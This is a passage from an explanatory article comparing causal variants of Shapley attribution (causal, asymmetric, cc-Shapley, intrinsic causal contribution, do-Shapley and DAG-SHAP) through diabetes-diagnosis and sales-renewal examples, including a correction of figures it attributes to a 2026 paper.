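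**Causal Shapley** values, from Heskes and colleagues, use the same formula but explain a prediction program's output instead of the real target. The diagnostic program's output does depend on carbohydrates. If we set the reading to 130 and average the output over everyone's breakfasts, we get 0.380. Carbohydrates then score ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.002 − 0.380) = −0.189, which makes a large breakfast look even more protective than the ordinary score does. This correctly describes the program, but not diabetes.

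**Asymmetric Shapley values**, proposed by Frye, Rowat and Feige in 2020, are computed by observing all the features but averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Carbohydrates must come before glucose, and at that point they are still uninformative, so they score zero and glucose gets the whole difference of −0.148. This looks ideal for a diagnosis, since the scores add up and none of the difference is attributed to breakfast.

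The method does worse with mediators. In the other example, sales calls must come first, so they get their full effect of 0.6, and interactions get only the 0.4 that sales calls didn't predict. If interactions were an exact copy of sales calls, interactions would score zero, even though a manager could change the renewal score by setting them directly.

Asymmetric values also depend on recording the right features. Suppose the doctor has no carbohydrate figure but has a café receipt showing exactly what the patient ate. Neither the receipt nor glucose affects the other, so both orders are allowed. The scores return to the ordinary −0.088 and −0.060, and the receipt appears to protect against diabetes. The cc-Shapley method from Martin and Haufe correctly gives the receipt zero, but it gives glucose only 0.027, because a receipt that someone has set contains no information about breakfast.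 The method assumes there are no hidden common causes, but breakfast is one here.

**Intrinsic causal contribution**, from a 2020 paper by Dominik Janzing and others, credits each variable only with what it doesn't inherit from its causes, by tracing the target back to the noise terms in the structural causal model. For the customer in the example, sales calls pass on 0.6 and the noise in interactions adds 0.4. In the graph for the glucose test, nothing influences diabetes, so its own noise term gets all the credit and the two features get none.

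The method was designed to divide up the target's uncertainty, and it gives different results when used that way. If sales calls and interactions both have a variance of 1, sales calls account for 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the renewal score, and the noise in interactions accounts for the other 64%. Jung and colleagues object that the method violates causal symmetry, because it can give different scores to two features that have identical effects when set. The method also needs more than a graph, because it has to reconstruct the noise terms from the data.

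### Choosing a score for a decision

For a company deciding what to change, the strongest argument for do-Shapley values is that they are zero for features with no effect on the outcome. The number of bugs a customer reports is a good predictor of renewal, so any score based on observing that feature may give it credit. But reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, so its do-Shapley value is zero. A doctor making a diagnosis needs a score that credits features for predicting the disease even if they don't cause it, because a method that gives the glucose reading zero discards evidence.

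Even among features that cause the outcome, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between a feature and its own causes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that setting a whole feature gives it credit for influence it only passes on. Their method, DAG-SHAP, sets the value that travels along a single arrow and leaves the feature's other arrows unchanged. Arrows into a feature have to be set before the arrows out of it, and a feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores.

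In the sales-call example, DAG-SHAP gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same as asymmetric Shapley values. The two methods can differ when sales calls also affect renewal directly. DAG-SHAP can then set that direct arrow after the arrow from interactions to renewal, so sales calls can share the credit for any joint effect of sales calls and interactions.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cause X₁ and a noise term that are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second feature is X₂ = X₁ + noise, and the target is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, setting whole features gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75, while DAG-SHAP gives 0.5 to each. That seems fair, because X₁ and the noise are each 0.5 above their averages. (The paper prints 0.75 and 1.25 for whole features and 1.5 and 0.5 for DAG-SHAP, because it subtracts zero where its formula requires the average outcome,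 which is 1. It then argues that X₁ deserves more credit than X₂, which the corrected scores don't support.)

Sun and colleagues say that DAG-SHAP is the only method that meets four requirements. One of these is that a feature should get credit only for its own influence and not for what it inherits. But a manager who can set the number of interactions directly has little reason to accept that requirement, because raising interactions by one unit raises the renewal score by 1, however the interactions came about.
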